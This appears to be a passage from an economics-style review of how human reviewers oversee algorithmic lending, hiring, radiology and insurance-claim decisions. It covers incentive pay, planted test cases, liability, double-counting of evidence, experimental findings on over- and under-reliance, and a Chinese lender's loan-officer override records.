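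Their second theorem covers every rule that depends only on which final decisions were correct, including bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other reviewers. Expected pay must still grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, but its lower bound rises much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p*. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, this bound doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, while the bound for linear pay rises tenfold.

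The proof of the second theorem also requires one fixed rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A firm that knows its algorithm's error rate can use a cheaper rule designed for that rate. At *p* = 1%, it could pay the reviewer about $82 for each batch of 100 cases without an error. The reviewer in the example would again choose an effort of 0.5, and the expected cost would be about 50 cents a case instead of $49.75. She would still miss the bonus about four times in ten, so a reviewer who dislikes risk would want more money. If the algorithm's error rate then fell to 0.1%, the same bonus would sustain an effort of less than 0.1, and the firm would have to move to batches of about 1,000. The firm would also need to know the right answer for every case in a batch, which a lender cannot know for applicants it refused.

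The model does not allow negative pay, but if the firm could fine the reviewer $50 for each missed error, it could secure the same effort with base pay of about 38 cents a case. One missed error would then cost her more than 130 cases' pay, which few people would accept. The firm could instead pay her a $50 bonus for each algorithmic error she corrects, at an expected cost of 25 cents a case. The theorems do not cover this bonus, because it depends on the algorithm's recommendation as well as on whether the final decision was correct. To pay it, the firm would have to find out which overrides were right, and a real reviewer, who can reverse correct decisions, would have a reason to override too often.

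A firm also may not want constant effort. If a missed error costs $5, the best effort in this example is 0.5 when *p* is 10% but only 0.05 when *p* is 1%, because there are fewer errors to catch. It may therefore make economic sense for a reviewer to relax as the algorithm improves. The paradox matters most when the remaining errors are expensive. If a missed error costs $50 and *p* is 1%, an effort of 0.5 saves the firm 25 cents a case and takes 12.5 cents' worth of work, but the firm would have to spend $49.75 a case to induce that effort through linear accuracy pay.

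### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting test cases. The firm occasionally shows the reviewer a recommendation it knows is wrong and pays her a bonus if she corrects it. She knows that some cases are tests but not which ones. If 5% of cases are tests and the bonus is $10, each unit of effort is worth 0.05 × $10 = 50 cents to her, so in the worked example she chooses an effort of 0.5. She catches half the tests, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × $10 = 25 cents per case. This cost does not depend on the algorithm's own error rate, so it stays the same however accurate the algorithm becomes. The firm must also pay to prepare the tests.

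A test case can be a correct recommendation that has been altered or a real mistake that somebody has since corrected. Altered cases are easier to produce in quantity, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. Recognising some of the tests reduces a reviewer's effort on the other cases but doesn't eliminate it. For example, if she thinks that an ordinary case has a 4% chance of being a test, her effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can spot every test before doing any work, she has no reason to examine the other cases.

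Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey answers and protein data and report that it cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by roughly 80% and 70%, respectively. The reviewers were simulated, however, so the results don't show how a loan officer would react. In these tests, the simulated reviewers responded to pay as the model assumed. In a further test, they responded more weakly than the firm expected, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives.

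In lending, an applicant is also waiting for an answer. Suppose a bank tested its reviewer by altering the recommendation on 5% of 10,000 live applications. A reviewer who caught half of the 500 altered recommendations would let 250 wrong ones through. If they took effect, the bank would refuse people who should have had loans and lend to people who should not. The bank could hold each test decision until its software had restored the original recommendation. But by then the reviewer might have telephoned the applicant's employer or asked for more documents, and a software fault could turn a test into a real refusal.

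Closed files avoid most of these problems. The bank could change the names and dates on old applications and mix them into the reviewer's queue, provided that it had the right to reuse them and that nothing the reviewer did could affect the original applicants. However, it is hard to know which of the original decisions were wrong. A loan can default even if the bank was right to approve it, because a bank that lends to people with a 5% risk of default expects one in 20 to default. Planting such loans as "errors" would reward reviewers for refusing reasonable applicants. Wrongful refusals would be scarce among the tests because the bank rarely finds out about them.

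Factual mistakes make better tests. The bank could enter a monthly income as an annual one or attach another person's bankruptcy to the file, and a careful reviewer could find the mistake in the documents. These tests would show whether reviewers read the file but reveal little about how well they judge a borrower's prospects. They also could not cover soft information, because a reviewer who telephoned the borrower would discover that the application was not real.

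Another risk comes from assuming that reviewers never reverse correct decisions. If the algorithm is wrong 1% of the time and another 5% of cases are tests with planted errors, about five-sixths of the errors the reviewer sees are planted. She may think the algorithm is less reliable than it is and override it more often. If she caught half the real errors, she would still make things worse overall by reversing more than about one in 200 correct decisions. The bank would therefore also need test cases with correct recommendations, and would have to reduce her bonus when she reversed them.

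With these precautions, planted tests on closed or invented files look feasible in lending, at least for keeping reviewers attentive to the documents. They may suit insurance claims better, because independent experts can often establish what a policy owed on a closed claim. The insurer can then plant a wrongful denial for which the correct answer is known.

### Liability for a wrong decision

Liability, like pay, can give people a reason to be careful. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask who should pay when a person follows an algorithm's bad advice and harms somebody else. In their model, a company chooses how accurate to make its algorithm and sells it to a user. When the algorithm's prediction is favourable, the user can make an effort to learn whether a risky action is worthwhile. If she finds that it isn't, she takes the safe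 option.

The reviewer's effort depends on the share of liability she bears and on how often she thinks the algorithm is wrong. Using the effort cost from the earlier example, suppose she would choose an effort of 0.5 when she is fully liable and knows the algorithm errs 10% of the time. If she believes it errs only 5% of the time, her effort falls to 0.25. If the maker also bears half the liability, it falls to 0.125.

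Obidzinski and Oytana find that full liability for the user is best when she judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly. She then has the right incentive to check, and the maker has the right incentive to improve the algorithm because the user will pay more for a better one. The user still puts less effort into checking as accuracy rises, but in this case her effort falls by the right amount.

When the user overestimates the algorithm, she checks too little, and the maker may also choose the wrong level of accuracy. If her confidence grows faster than the algorithm's real accuracy, the maker can profit by investing more in accuracy than it is worth. Moving some liability to the maker reduces this overinvestment. The effect on checking is harder to predict, because the user has less at stake but the algorithm is also less accurate, which gives her more reason to check. Whether shared liability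 is an improvement overall depends on quantities that a court or legislature would find hard to measure.

Two of the model's assumptions limit how far it applies to a bank. It treats the user as a single decision-maker, but in a bank the institution is liable and an employee does the checking. The bank would have to turn its liability into an incentive for the employee, which brings back the problem of paying for effort it cannot see. The model also assumes that the user always responds to an unfavourable prediction by taking the safe option without checking. In lending, this would mean accepting every recommended refusal, so the model is of little use for studying wrongful refusals.

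### Who should make the decision

A firm could also avoid the problem by letting either the person or the algorithm decide alone. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, used simulations to compare these options with having the person and the algorithm work together. In complex tasks, the combination could have the highest economic value, but only if the person and the machine improved on each other's work. Otherwise it could do worse than either alone, because the gains did not cover the added costs.

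*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason that combining a reviewer's judgment with an algorithm's advice might fail even when the reviewer makes a full effort and the advice is informative. People tend to treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

One of their medical examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags. But if the doctor and the algorithm had read the same scan in the same way, the probability would still be 6.5% after the second flag, and a doctor who treated the flags as independent would greatly overestimate it.

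The same thing could easily happen in underwriting. An applicant's missed payments lower her score, and the reviewer then sees both the low score and a credit report that lists the missed payments. If the reviewer treats the report as separate confirmation of the score, he counts the missed payments twice.

In the full model, a human reviewer and an algorithm each estimate an unknown quantity, which in lending might be a borrower's risk. Each has information of a certain precision, where higher precision means smaller errors. Overlap is the share of the algorithm's information that the reviewer already has. The table uses the formulas of Amin and colleagues with an overlap of 60%. The reviewer's information and what was known beforehand each have a precision of 1. The entries are average squared errors, so lower is better.

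| Precision of the algorithm | Reviewer alone | Algorithm alone | Reviewer with advice, counting overlap twice | Reviewer with advice, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

Advice from the weak algorithm makes the double-counting reviewer's decisions slightly worse. When the algorithm is as precise as she is, she does better with its advice than either does alone. Once it is clearly more precise, the firm should let it decide, because she still gives too much weight to the facts they share. A reviewer who allowed for the overlap would improve on the algorithm in every row, though by very little in the last.

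Amin and colleagues show that advice always helps the double-counting reviewer if the overlap is below 50%. Above 50%, advice from a weak algorithm does harm. With the precisions in the table, combining the reviewer and the algorithm is never the best choice if the overlap is above 75%, and the firm should give the decision to whichever is more precise. Amin and colleagues also conclude that full automation eventually becomes the best choice as algorithms improve, provided that reviewers keep double-counting.

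How far this applies to lenders depends on the size of the overlap in real underwriting, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work. The overlap is probably large when a reviewer reads the same credit report the algorithm scored. Amin and colleagues also assume that the reviewer ignores the overlap completely, but an experienced underwriter may allow for some of it.

Amin and colleagues suggest training algorithms to predict what people miss. A lender could also reduce the overlap by asking the reviewer to record what she learns from the borrower before she sees the credit report or the score. In this model, if there were no overlap, a reviewer advised by the algorithm would always do better than the algorithm alone, however precise it became. But a reviewer who never opened the file could not notice that the income was wrong or that the bankruptcy belonged to someone else. The lender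 might have to assign one employee to check the recorded facts and another to gather information missing from the file, then use the algorithm to combine the results.

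## Experiments with people who review algorithmic advice

Whether human review is worthwhile depends on how hard people look for an algorithm's errors and how much weight they give its advice, and experiments can measure both. The experiments in this section studied recruiters, radiologists and members of the public rather than underwriters. But the researchers had a right answer or a reasonable stand-in for every case, which lenders never have for the applicants they refuse.

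### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that reviewers become less careful when an algorithm is good. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each for a software job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from the records of people who took an international test of adult skills, so he knew each candidate's mathematical ability.

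Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter one of three algorithms or none. He told recruiters how accurate their algorithm was and let them practise with it before they reviewed the 32 résumés that counted. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The figures in the table account for differences between the recruiters.

| Algorithm's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
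|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% algorithm clearly spent more time on each résumé than those with the 85% algorithm, who spent about as long as those with none. The difference therefore seems to come from the weaker algorithm making people work harder.

The difference in accuracy between these two groups is much less certain, since a gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker algorithm scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, a difference of borderline statistical significance. These results are weak evidence that a better algorithm leads to worse decisions.

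The gap between recruiters and their algorithm, shown in the same table, is larger and matters more for oversight. Recruiters with the 85% algorithm were right only 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Given how often they followed it, they must have reversed about 18 correct recommendations in every 100 decisions and corrected only about 8 wrong ones, well short of the break-even point for overrides. Even recruiters who knew that their algorithm was right more than 99% of the time overrode it in 15% of cases.

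Recruiters who had used AI advice before gained less from the near-perfect algorithm than those who had not (8 points against 14), but more from the 75% algorithm (5 points against 2). These groups were small, so the differences are uncertain, but they fit Dell'Acqua's view that experienced people rely more on their own judgement whether or not the algorithm is better.

### Why a better algorithm could lead to worse decisions

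Dell'Acqua uses a model to explain how accuracy could fall in principle. A recruiter sees the algorithm's signal about a candidate and works out the chance that following it would be a mistake. She can then make the effort to learn the truth about the candidate, or follow the signal without checking. She checks only if the chance of a mistake is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a share of what a correct decision is worth to her.

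Suppose half the candidates are good and checking costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision. Dell'Acqua's formulas imply that with a useless algorithm, the reviewer checks every candidate and all the final decisions are right. With an algorithm that is 75% accurate by itself, she checks 80% of candidates, and 99.0% of the final decisions are right. With one that is 87.5% accurate, she checks only 41%, and final accuracy falls to 98.4%. Final accuracy rises again as the algorithm approaches perfection.

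The loss in this example is small, and many firms would accept it to save about half the recruiter's work. The model also assumes that checking always reveals the truth, so algorithm aversion can't do harm in it. A recruiter who distrusts the algorithm checks more often and gets more decisions right. The real recruiters who overrode the 85% algorithm could not always find the truth by checking. Underwriters can't either, because reading a file won't tell them whether an applicant will lose her job next year.

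A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others combined 106 experiments comparing people, algorithms and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the algorithm, but worse than the algorithm alone when the algorithm was more accurate. In two experiments, Nikhil Agarwal of MIT and others studied which cases people should decide and why people use good advice badly.

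### What a prediction is worth to a reviewer

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 Americans to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For every statement, participants saw a probability that it was true. The researchers derived these probabilities from the language model GPT-4o and adjusted them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements marked 70% were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20.

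Participants who saw the algorithm's predictions got 73.5% of the statements right, compared with the 73.3% they would have got right by following the algorithm. These averages are similar, but the results differed widely between cases, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated people's accuracy separately for each probability shown. The table gives the estimates for three of these probabilities, along with results from a later group who judged statements without seeing the algorithm's predictions.

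| Probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of following it | Accuracy of people who saw it | Accuracy of people who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | 61% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | 74% |

The algorithm's confident predictions helped people a great deal, but people would have done slightly better by always following them. Its uncertain predictions didn't help, though people did better than the algorithm on those statements. People did worse than the algorithm when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

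These estimates can also help a firm decide whether to make its predictions less precise to keep reviewers alert. Suppose there are two equally large groups of statements, one marked 24% and the other 81%. People shown those figures would be right about 76% of the time on average. If the researchers had instead marked every statement with the average of the two figures, about 52%, people would have been right only 62% to 64% of the time. They might have worked harder, but not enough to make up for the lost information. Less precise predictions could still be worthwhile in a setting where they increase effort more.

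### Automating the confident cases

The estimates suggest a simple division of labour in which the algorithm decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 2,000 new participants, each of whom tried five arrangements. The table adds full automation for comparison. Its last column gives the average time people spent per statement, counting automated statements as zero.

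| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without predictions | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide everything and see every prediction | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad predictions | 72.5% | 45 |
| Algorithm decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| Algorithm decides confident cases, people decide the rest without individual predictions | 74.7% | 16 |
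| Algorithm decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the predictions | 74.9% | 20 |

Many firms describe human oversight as showing people every prediction and letting them decide. This was less accurate than full automation, and dividing the cases was more accurate than either. The difference between the last two rows is too small to distinguish from chance, so nearly all the benefit came from choosing the right cases for people to decide. Agarwal and colleagues also used a statistical formula to combine people's own estimates with the algorithm's in every case. This method was 75.3% accurate, hardly better than dividing the cases.

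The method assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, regardless of the wording or what the number is based on. This was not exactly true; for example, statements on which the algorithm was confident were also a little easier for people. But predictions based on the first experiment were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy for all five arrangements, which is close enough to make the method useful.

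A lender could apply the same method without testing every possible workflow. To calculate which cases to automate, it would need to know how accurate its reviewers were at each level of predicted risk. It would also need to estimate whether the applicants its reviewers refused would have repaid, either by approving some of them at random or by another method.

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that had web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw all its predictions and made every decision, estimated accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would still send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but their contribution to accuracy would drop from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These estimates assume that people would react to the new model's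 probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's.

Even in the cases where the GPT-4o system was confident enough to decide alone, about one in five of its answers was wrong. People would have made more mistakes on those cases overall, but they might have caught some of the algorithm's mistakes. In lending, an algorithm may refuse an applicant with high confidence because her file contains someone else's bankruptcy. Under selective automation, no reviewer would look at her case unless she complained or a separate check found the error.

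### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Underwriters may have more in common with radiologists than with people who judge Wikipedia statements for small payments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an algorithm's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The algorithm used only the X-ray. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each reading with the average opinion of five chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

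The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the algorithm's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use information that the algorithm lacked.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Predictions helped when the algorithm put the probability of a condition near zero, and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability. The harm is puzzling because a person who understood how reliable a prediction was could always give it little weight.

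Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues modelled this double-counting in theory.

Suppose a condition appears in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the condition, while the algorithm estimates 30%. The algorithm probably detected the same shadow and rated it as less likely to indicate the condition, so she should lower her estimate. But if she treats the 30% as separate evidence, she will become more concerned because it is above the usual 10%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would wrongly raise her estimate from 50% to about 59%. The increase is small because she also gives the algorithm too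 little weight.

A score only slightly riskier than average should likewise reassure an underwriter who has already noticed a late payment, but she might take it as a second warning.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the patients should go to either the radiologist alone or the algorithm alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the algorithm's predictions. Many more cases would suit assisted review if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. One limitation is that the reference standard comes from a panel of specialists, who can share a mistake. But the main results held under several other ways of constructing the standard, including one that used only cases on which the panel's view was clear.

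### Aversion and automation bias in the same reviewer

The same reviewer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, even though they sound like opposites. She can check the algorithm's advice too little and still give her own opinion too much weight.

The fact-checking participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the algorithm was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. This is not necessarily a mistake, since confident predictions leave fewer errors to find. But the participants were also overconfident in their own judgments. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

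An underwriter might behave the same way when an algorithm strongly recommends refusing a loan. She skims the file because the answer seems obvious, notices that the applicant has had the same job for twelve years, and approves the loan. She has done too little work to find a real error and has trusted too much in one fact, which the algorithm had probably already taken into account.

In the fact-checking experiment, people's overconfidence in their own information lowered accuracy more than their drop in effort did. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the algorithm would have added only 0.1 points. The drop in effort made people's own information less accurate mainly when the algorithm was confident that a statement was false, and even then the effect was modest.

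The radiologists underweighted the algorithm's evidence much more than the fact-checkers did. A person who combined two independent sources of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the algorithm's 0.26, while the fact-checkers gave theirs 1.6 and the algorithm's 0.8. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. With one experiment of each kind, this is only a guess. The distinction matters to a lender because underwriters who overrate themselves need to see their own record, while those who distrust the algorithm need to see the algorithm's record.

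### When the algorithm accuses someone of lying

Insurers use algorithms to look for fraudulent claims, and following the advice can mean accusing a customer of lying. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested how members of the public respond to such advice. Their 373 participants each read ten short accounts, half of them deceptive. Many of the accounts described surgery or a car accident, and participants learned that the writer might have lied to get more money from an insurer.

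Participants saw verdicts from an invented algorithm, each with a stated level of confidence. Researchers set the algorithm to be right either 54% or 89% of the time. People followed the accurate version more than the inaccurate one. But the higher the stated confidence, the more they departed from the verdict, especially if it was a verdict of deception. Their involvement either worsened the algorithm's performance or made no difference.

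Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their ability to detect lies. In earlier work they cite, accuracy at detecting lies was about 55% for ordinary people, about 59% for experts, and 69% to 77% for machine-learning models on the same kind of material. They also suggest that people normally assume others are honest and dislike the social consequences of accusing someone.

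That reluctance was a mistake in the experiment, but it could be reasonable in an insurer's claims department, where most customers are honest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and an algorithm classifies 89% of both the honest and the fraudulent claims correctly. It will flag 445 fraudulent claims and 1,045 honest ones, so 70% of the flagged claims will be honest. A reviewer who hesitates to accept the algorithm's flags may therefore protect many honest claimants. An insurer should show reviewers how often flagged claims have turned out to be fraudulent, because the algorithm's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that rate.

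### What researchers have tried

Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance to earn a $120 bonus that depended on the accuracy of their estimates, and found no significant difference in the results. This is not surprising, because the radiologists were not neglecting the task (they took 4% longer when they saw the algorithm's predictions), and extra pay does not teach people how to combine two overlapping pieces of evidence.

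Explaining the algorithm to people did not ensure that they used its advice well either. The radiologists watched a training video, read about the algorithm's record and saw its output for fifty example patients. They still gave it too little weight, though only 16% of them said afterwards that it was inaccurate. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their algorithm's accuracy and had practised with it on eight résumés, learning the right answer each time. A lender should not expect a training session or an accuracy figure on the screen to produce sensible overrides.

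In fact-checking, people shown one of three broad predictions were as accurate as those shown exact probabilities. This may be useful to lenders that prefer labels such as "low risk" and "high risk", but simpler displays do not correct the human errors. Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggerating the algorithm's confidence to offset the low weight people give it. They warn that the benefit may fade as people learn that the numbers are inflated. In a bank, exaggeration would also give reviewers false information about applicants.

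A firm can limit how far reviewers may depart from the algorithm. According to Loconte and colleagues, a 2021 experiment on lie detection by Kleinberg and Verschuere compared letting people overrule an algorithm freely with letting them adjust its output within set limits. The algorithm was 69% accurate by itself, but accuracy fell to about the level of chance when people could change its output in either way. The limits evidently left people enough room to undo the algorithm's advantage.

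This evidence gives little reason to give reviewers a deliberately weaker algorithm. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the 75%-accurate algorithm spent about ten extra seconds on each résumé but were only about as accurate as the algorithm alone. The firm could have achieved 85% accuracy by using the better algorithm without recruiters.

Of these remedies, selective automation has the best experimental support. It gives the algorithm the cases it handles better than people do, so people don't have to change how they think. For the remaining cases, hiding the algorithm's prediction does little harm if the prediction is uncertain, and it prevents the reviewer from counting the same evidence twice.

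### From X-rays and résumés to loans and claims

People probably misuse accurate advice in lending too, since studies have found this among recruiters, radiologists and the public. The problem may even be worse in lending, where feedback is slow and incomplete. Fact-checkers overrated themselves even though they saw the right answer after every statement. An underwriter may wait two years to learn that she approved a bad loan, and she usually never finds out whether an applicant she refused would have repaid.

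The human contribution on uncertain cases is less likely to carry over to lending. Fact-checkers beat the algorithm on those statements partly because they could look things up, whereas GPT-4o had no web access in that experiment. They reported using outside sources for 64% of all statements. An underwriter who rereads the same credit report the algorithm used has no such advantage. She might have one if she telephones the borrower, as the Chinese loan officers in Liu's study did, or asks for documents that the algorithm has not seen. But in the auto-loan trial, underwriters were furthest behind the machine on complex loans.

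Lenders would also have to define an uncertain case differently from a fact-checking algorithm, which is least certain at 50%. A lender is least certain at its cut-off, which is a 10% chance of default in the earlier example, where a good loan earns $300 and a default costs $2,700. At 10%, the bank expects to gain nothing by either lending or refusing, so a reviewer's mistakes cost it little on average and any new information she finds is a gain. At 2%, each loan is worth $240 to the bank on average, so a reviewer who refuses such applicants without good reason soon becomes expensive. This supports sending the middle of the range to people, although the decision still matters to the applicants near the cut-off.

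None of these experiments tested how people look for very rare errors over a long period. The recruiters' algorithms were wrong in 15% or 25% of cases, apart from the near-perfect one, and GPT-4o was wrong in more than a quarter. Participants worked through a few dozen cases, or a few hundred at most. An underwriter who reviews decisions every working day for years, when only one in a hundred is wrong, may become much less attentive than the experiments suggest. She may also find it safer for her career to agree with the algorithm than to explain to her manager an override that went wrong.

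Deciding whether a policy covers a claim resembles fact-checking more than lending does. A reviewer can often look up whether the policy was in force or whether it excludes the treatment, so extra effort can settle the question. Human review may therefore improve decisions more in claims than in lending. But an insurer that automated every denial its AI was confident about would fail to pay some customers money it owed them, and the experiments counted a wrongful denial as no worse than any other mistake.

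## Records from lenders whose staff can override the algorithm

Experiments with reviewers are usually short, while a lender's own records can cover thousands of real decisions by people whose pay depends on them. But the records show only what happened after a loan officer decided, not what would have happened if she had followed the algorithm. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, try to estimate those unobserved outcomes using records from a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang.

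### A lender that brought its officers back

Between 2016 and 2020, the company's loan officers assessed applications themselves. From 2021 to mid-2023, it used full automation. Since then, officers have made the final decision after reading the algorithm's recommendation.

The company brought people back partly because regulators capped its interest rates at 24%. A lender can normally make up for high risk by charging more. If its money cost nothing and borrowers who defaulted repaid nothing, a lender making one-year loans at 36% would break even with about 26% of borrowers defaulting. At 24%, it would break even with only about 19% defaulting. A capped lender therefore has to tell good risks from bad more accurately among weaker applicants. Competition was also pushing the company towards a broader range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more. Neither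 reason implies that the algorithm's predictions had got worse.

The algorithm uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term even when it advises refusing the loan. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who spends about 30 minutes in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the decision and must record her reasons.

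Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the algorithm.

| Average terms | Algorithm's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The algorithm had advised refusing 61% of these borrowers. Officers rarely refused anyone it had approved, according to the company, though they cut the limit by at least 10% on about a quarter of the loans. Human review at this lender mainly gave applicants a second chance after a refusal or a way to get a larger, cheaper loan. It did much less to catch applicants whom the algorithm had wrongly approved.

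### How the study values an override

For each loan, Chen and colleagues calculate the officer's contribution as

100 × (actual profit − hypothetical profit on the algorithm's terms) / amount borrowed

Actual profit is the borrower's payments, discounted at the rate banks charge each other, minus the amount lent. Hypothetical profit is harder to calculate because borrowers draw on a credit limit as they need it, and a different limit might have changed how much they drew.

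In the paper's example, the algorithm recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, the borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933 yuan. The algorithm's limit was half the officer's, so Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid it in the same pattern. At the algorithm's higher rate, the company would then have made 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed.

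If the algorithm advised refusing a loan, they assume the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate.

By this method, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and 12,109 on the algorithm's. The officers' average contribution was 0.21% of the amount borrowed, with a standard deviation of about 6%. Officers reduced profit on 43% of the loans, and their largest reductions were bigger than their largest increases. Contributions ranged from −23.6% to 11.4% after Chen and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end.

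### Better and worse overrides

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written reasons to find out what distinguished good changes from bad ones. Research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and a language model trained on their work classified the rest. The table compares the officers' contribution on loans with and without each feature. A difference of +0.46 is worth 460 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan.

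| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +0.37 |
| Officer discussed the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| A client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
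| Officer approved the loan in the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Officer requested documents the algorithm had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Application came through staff in a remote province | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
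| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |

The features associated with better overrides are mostly soft information. For example, one officer wrote that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The algorithm had data on the debt but probably not on the reason for it.

Personal ties and targets had larger effects than most of the soft information. The company assigned applications at random, so officers could not choose to handle applicants who shared their origins, which makes the result for shared origins more convincing than most. The company displayed approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues made worse changes, perhaps because they were hurrying to catch up. The results for busy hours and holidays fit the idea that tired officers judge less well.

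The evidence for algorithm aversion is weaker. One officer did claim that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But Chen and colleagues infer aversion from two indirect signs. The first is that officers made poor changes when a borrower had several loans, where Chen and colleagues expect the algorithm to have an advantage. The officers may simply have found these cases difficult, as the underwriters in the auto-loan trial did with complex loans. The second is that officers requested documents the algorithm had already processed. An officer who asks for a bank statement may be checking a figure that looks wrong, which is part of a reviewer's job. The result for these requests was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included all twelve features together.

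Together, these features explained only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution. A manager could use them to improve working conditions, but not to predict which overrides will lose money.

### When the company began to count defaults

Until mid-2024, the company paid officers a salary and a bonus without explicitly considering the quality of their loans. On July 1, it began giving equal weight to the number of loans approved and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. The table shows the features whose effect changed most clearly. Asterisks mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

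| Feature of the loan | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Support from family | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Prospects of the business | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Same province | −1.57 | −0.31* |
| Staff in a remote province | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer behind colleagues | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Request for processed documents | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00* | −0.60 |

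Once defaults counted against officers, their use of soft information was associated with better changes to the algorithm's decisions, and personal ties did much less harm. But officers who were behind their colleagues or working in the busiest hours did worse than before. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the algorithm when they had more at stake, and that the extra care tired them.

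The new policy may not have caused all of this. The company kept no officers under the old policy for comparison, and at about the same time it separated the lending department from the one that finds applicants. The analysis also leaves out loans with drawings that were not yet due, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year than from the first.

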